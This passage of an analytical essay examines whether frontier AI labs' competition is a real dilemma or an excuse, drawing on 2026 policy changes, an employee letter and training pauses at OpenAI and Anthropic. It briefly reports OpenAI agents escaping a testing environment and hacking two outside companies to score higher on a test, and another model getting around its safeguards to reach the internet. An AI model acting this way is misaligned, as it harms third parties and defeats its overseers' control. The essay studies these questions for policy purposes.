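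These promises count against the excuse reading, because a company that only wanted a pretext would have no reason to say when it would no longer apply. But they commit Anthropic to fairly little. The company decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and the promises don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the case Armstrong and his colleagues worried about most.

In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons that have little to do with rivals. The company often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards the old policy called for might be impossible for one company to achieve, and the RAND research institute had described the highest standard of security as "currently not possible". But a company that can't meet a standard can stop, as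 the old pledge required, so Anthropic needs competition to explain why it wouldn't. It seems to have had several reasons, and we can't tell from its documents whether it would have kept the pledge without rivals.

### The letter and the first pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

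A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, staff at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed, including senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but placed the need for it "at some point in the future".

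People caught in a dilemma would want a rule that binds everyone equally, so the letter fits the anticipation reading. It is weak evidence, though, because a company that doesn't expect a rule can safely support one. There is also a practical reason to appeal to government. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the companies from agreeing to such a rule among themselves.

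In August, OpenAI went further without waiting for a rule. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks, according to the training firm SmarterX. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, which Park described as a first for a leading AI company. SmarterX says OpenAI's new safety monitoring would require about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

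The pauses are hard to reconcile with the view that companies will race no matter how large the danger. They are easier to explain if accidents seriously hurt the company that causes them, as in the models where careless developers may be found out.

But OpenAI didn't stop for long. In early September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which Fortune (2026) describes as the first model the company rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Three days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for a slower pace, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki says the strongest argument he sees for moving fast is that good AI systems will have to defend people against dangerous ones, but he warns against letting this become "an excuse for recklessness".

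The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show whether competition was an excuse. Either lender in the dilemma would dismiss its checkers while sincerely campaigning for a law against doing so, and a company that only wanted to look responsible would do the same.

Later in September another OpenAI model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and Reuters reported that it had also shelved a planned release. Meanwhile Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. According to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, he cited Meta's delay of one of its own models for safety reasons. If he is right that a company can delay a model on its own without losing too much, the payoffs don't form a dilemma.

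### A delay without an agreement

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with Zuckerberg. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The only step Anthropic took alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It left limits on speed to governments and the industry acting together, as the anticipation reading would predict.

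Anthropic took a more expensive step on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had postponed pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January at the earliest. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow (Mynavi News, 2026, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*).

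Anthropic's rivals had not all slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had promised in February to delay under two conditions, and if the race is that close, neither seems to have held. So a company may slow down even when it expects its rivals to gain, at least for a while and in part. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that the delay doesn't cover smaller internal research, which will make up for some of the lost time.

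In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes stopping altogether, for three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first concerns competition, and the other two would be just as good if Anthropic had no rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined it, and suspects that he would still say no. That is the right question for telling anticipation from excuse, and it would be worth asking every company that blames the race.

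Even a sincere answer might not show how much competition matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* splits the incentive to race into parts that come from discounting the future, the hazard imposed on others, and the contest. An impatient company would take some risks for early profits even if it had no competitors.

Critics also suspect that the calls to slow down are self-interested. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the proposed rules would let established companies, which can afford many lawyers, shut out everyone else.

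### What the pauses cost

OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, but neither seems to have publicly quantified it. Nobody appears to have measured whether either company lost customers, staff or position because it paused, so the selection reading is untested for these events.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He also describes competition working in favour of safety, which he calls a "race to the top". By his account, when new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This would be a feedback loop, but the evidence is his own recollection. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would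 give the other companies a false idea of how much it matters.

The record $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public can't settle the question either, because the listing was on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay.

A single pause is also a poor test of selection, because the gap it leaves doesn't widen. But if a company that normally doubles in size every year lost six weeks of growth on each of two models a year, after five years it would be less than half as large as it would have been without the pauses. Researchers would therefore have to follow repeated pauses, comparing the sales, job acceptances and test results of companies that paused with those of similar companies that didn't, starting before the pauses began. They would also have to allow for the accidents that prompted some of the pauses, since those could drive customers away by themselves.

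### What each side would have to predict

Pauses at two companies don't refute Critch's claim that some processes play out whichever agents take part, because such a process can continue when some participants stop. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August's lull to the yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car until the danger has passed. But a yellow flag forbids overtaking, and he notes that the AI companies had no formal agreement, so Google was free to move ahead.

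If the pauses only interrupted the race, the other companies should overtake those that paused, which would then either resume quickly or fall behind permanently. The frontier as a whole would advance almost as fast as before. This prediction also needs a deadline, because if a pause of any length counts as an interruption, no evidence could count against the claim that the companies are racing.

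If the pauses show that the race can be stopped, we would expect them to spread and lengthen even while a rival keeps releasing models, and we would expect companies that pause to keep their customers and staff. Pauses of a few weeks after each accident would not be enough to show this.

The law Amodei proposes would test the selection reading more severely. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and he puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most. If each wait set American companies back by its full length and Chinese companies didn't slow down at all, the lead would be gone after two to six generations of models. It should take more generations than that, since other research would continue during the wait. If the American companies kept their lead anyway, waiting would have set them back much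 less than the argument from competition implies.

A smaller test will come in January 2027. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. If it does so while Google keeps releasing models, that will count against the claim that competition sets the pace whatever a company wants. If it starts training with the work unfinished and cites its rivals as the reason, the anticipation reading will look much stronger. If it finishes the work and starts on time, we will learn very little about the race.
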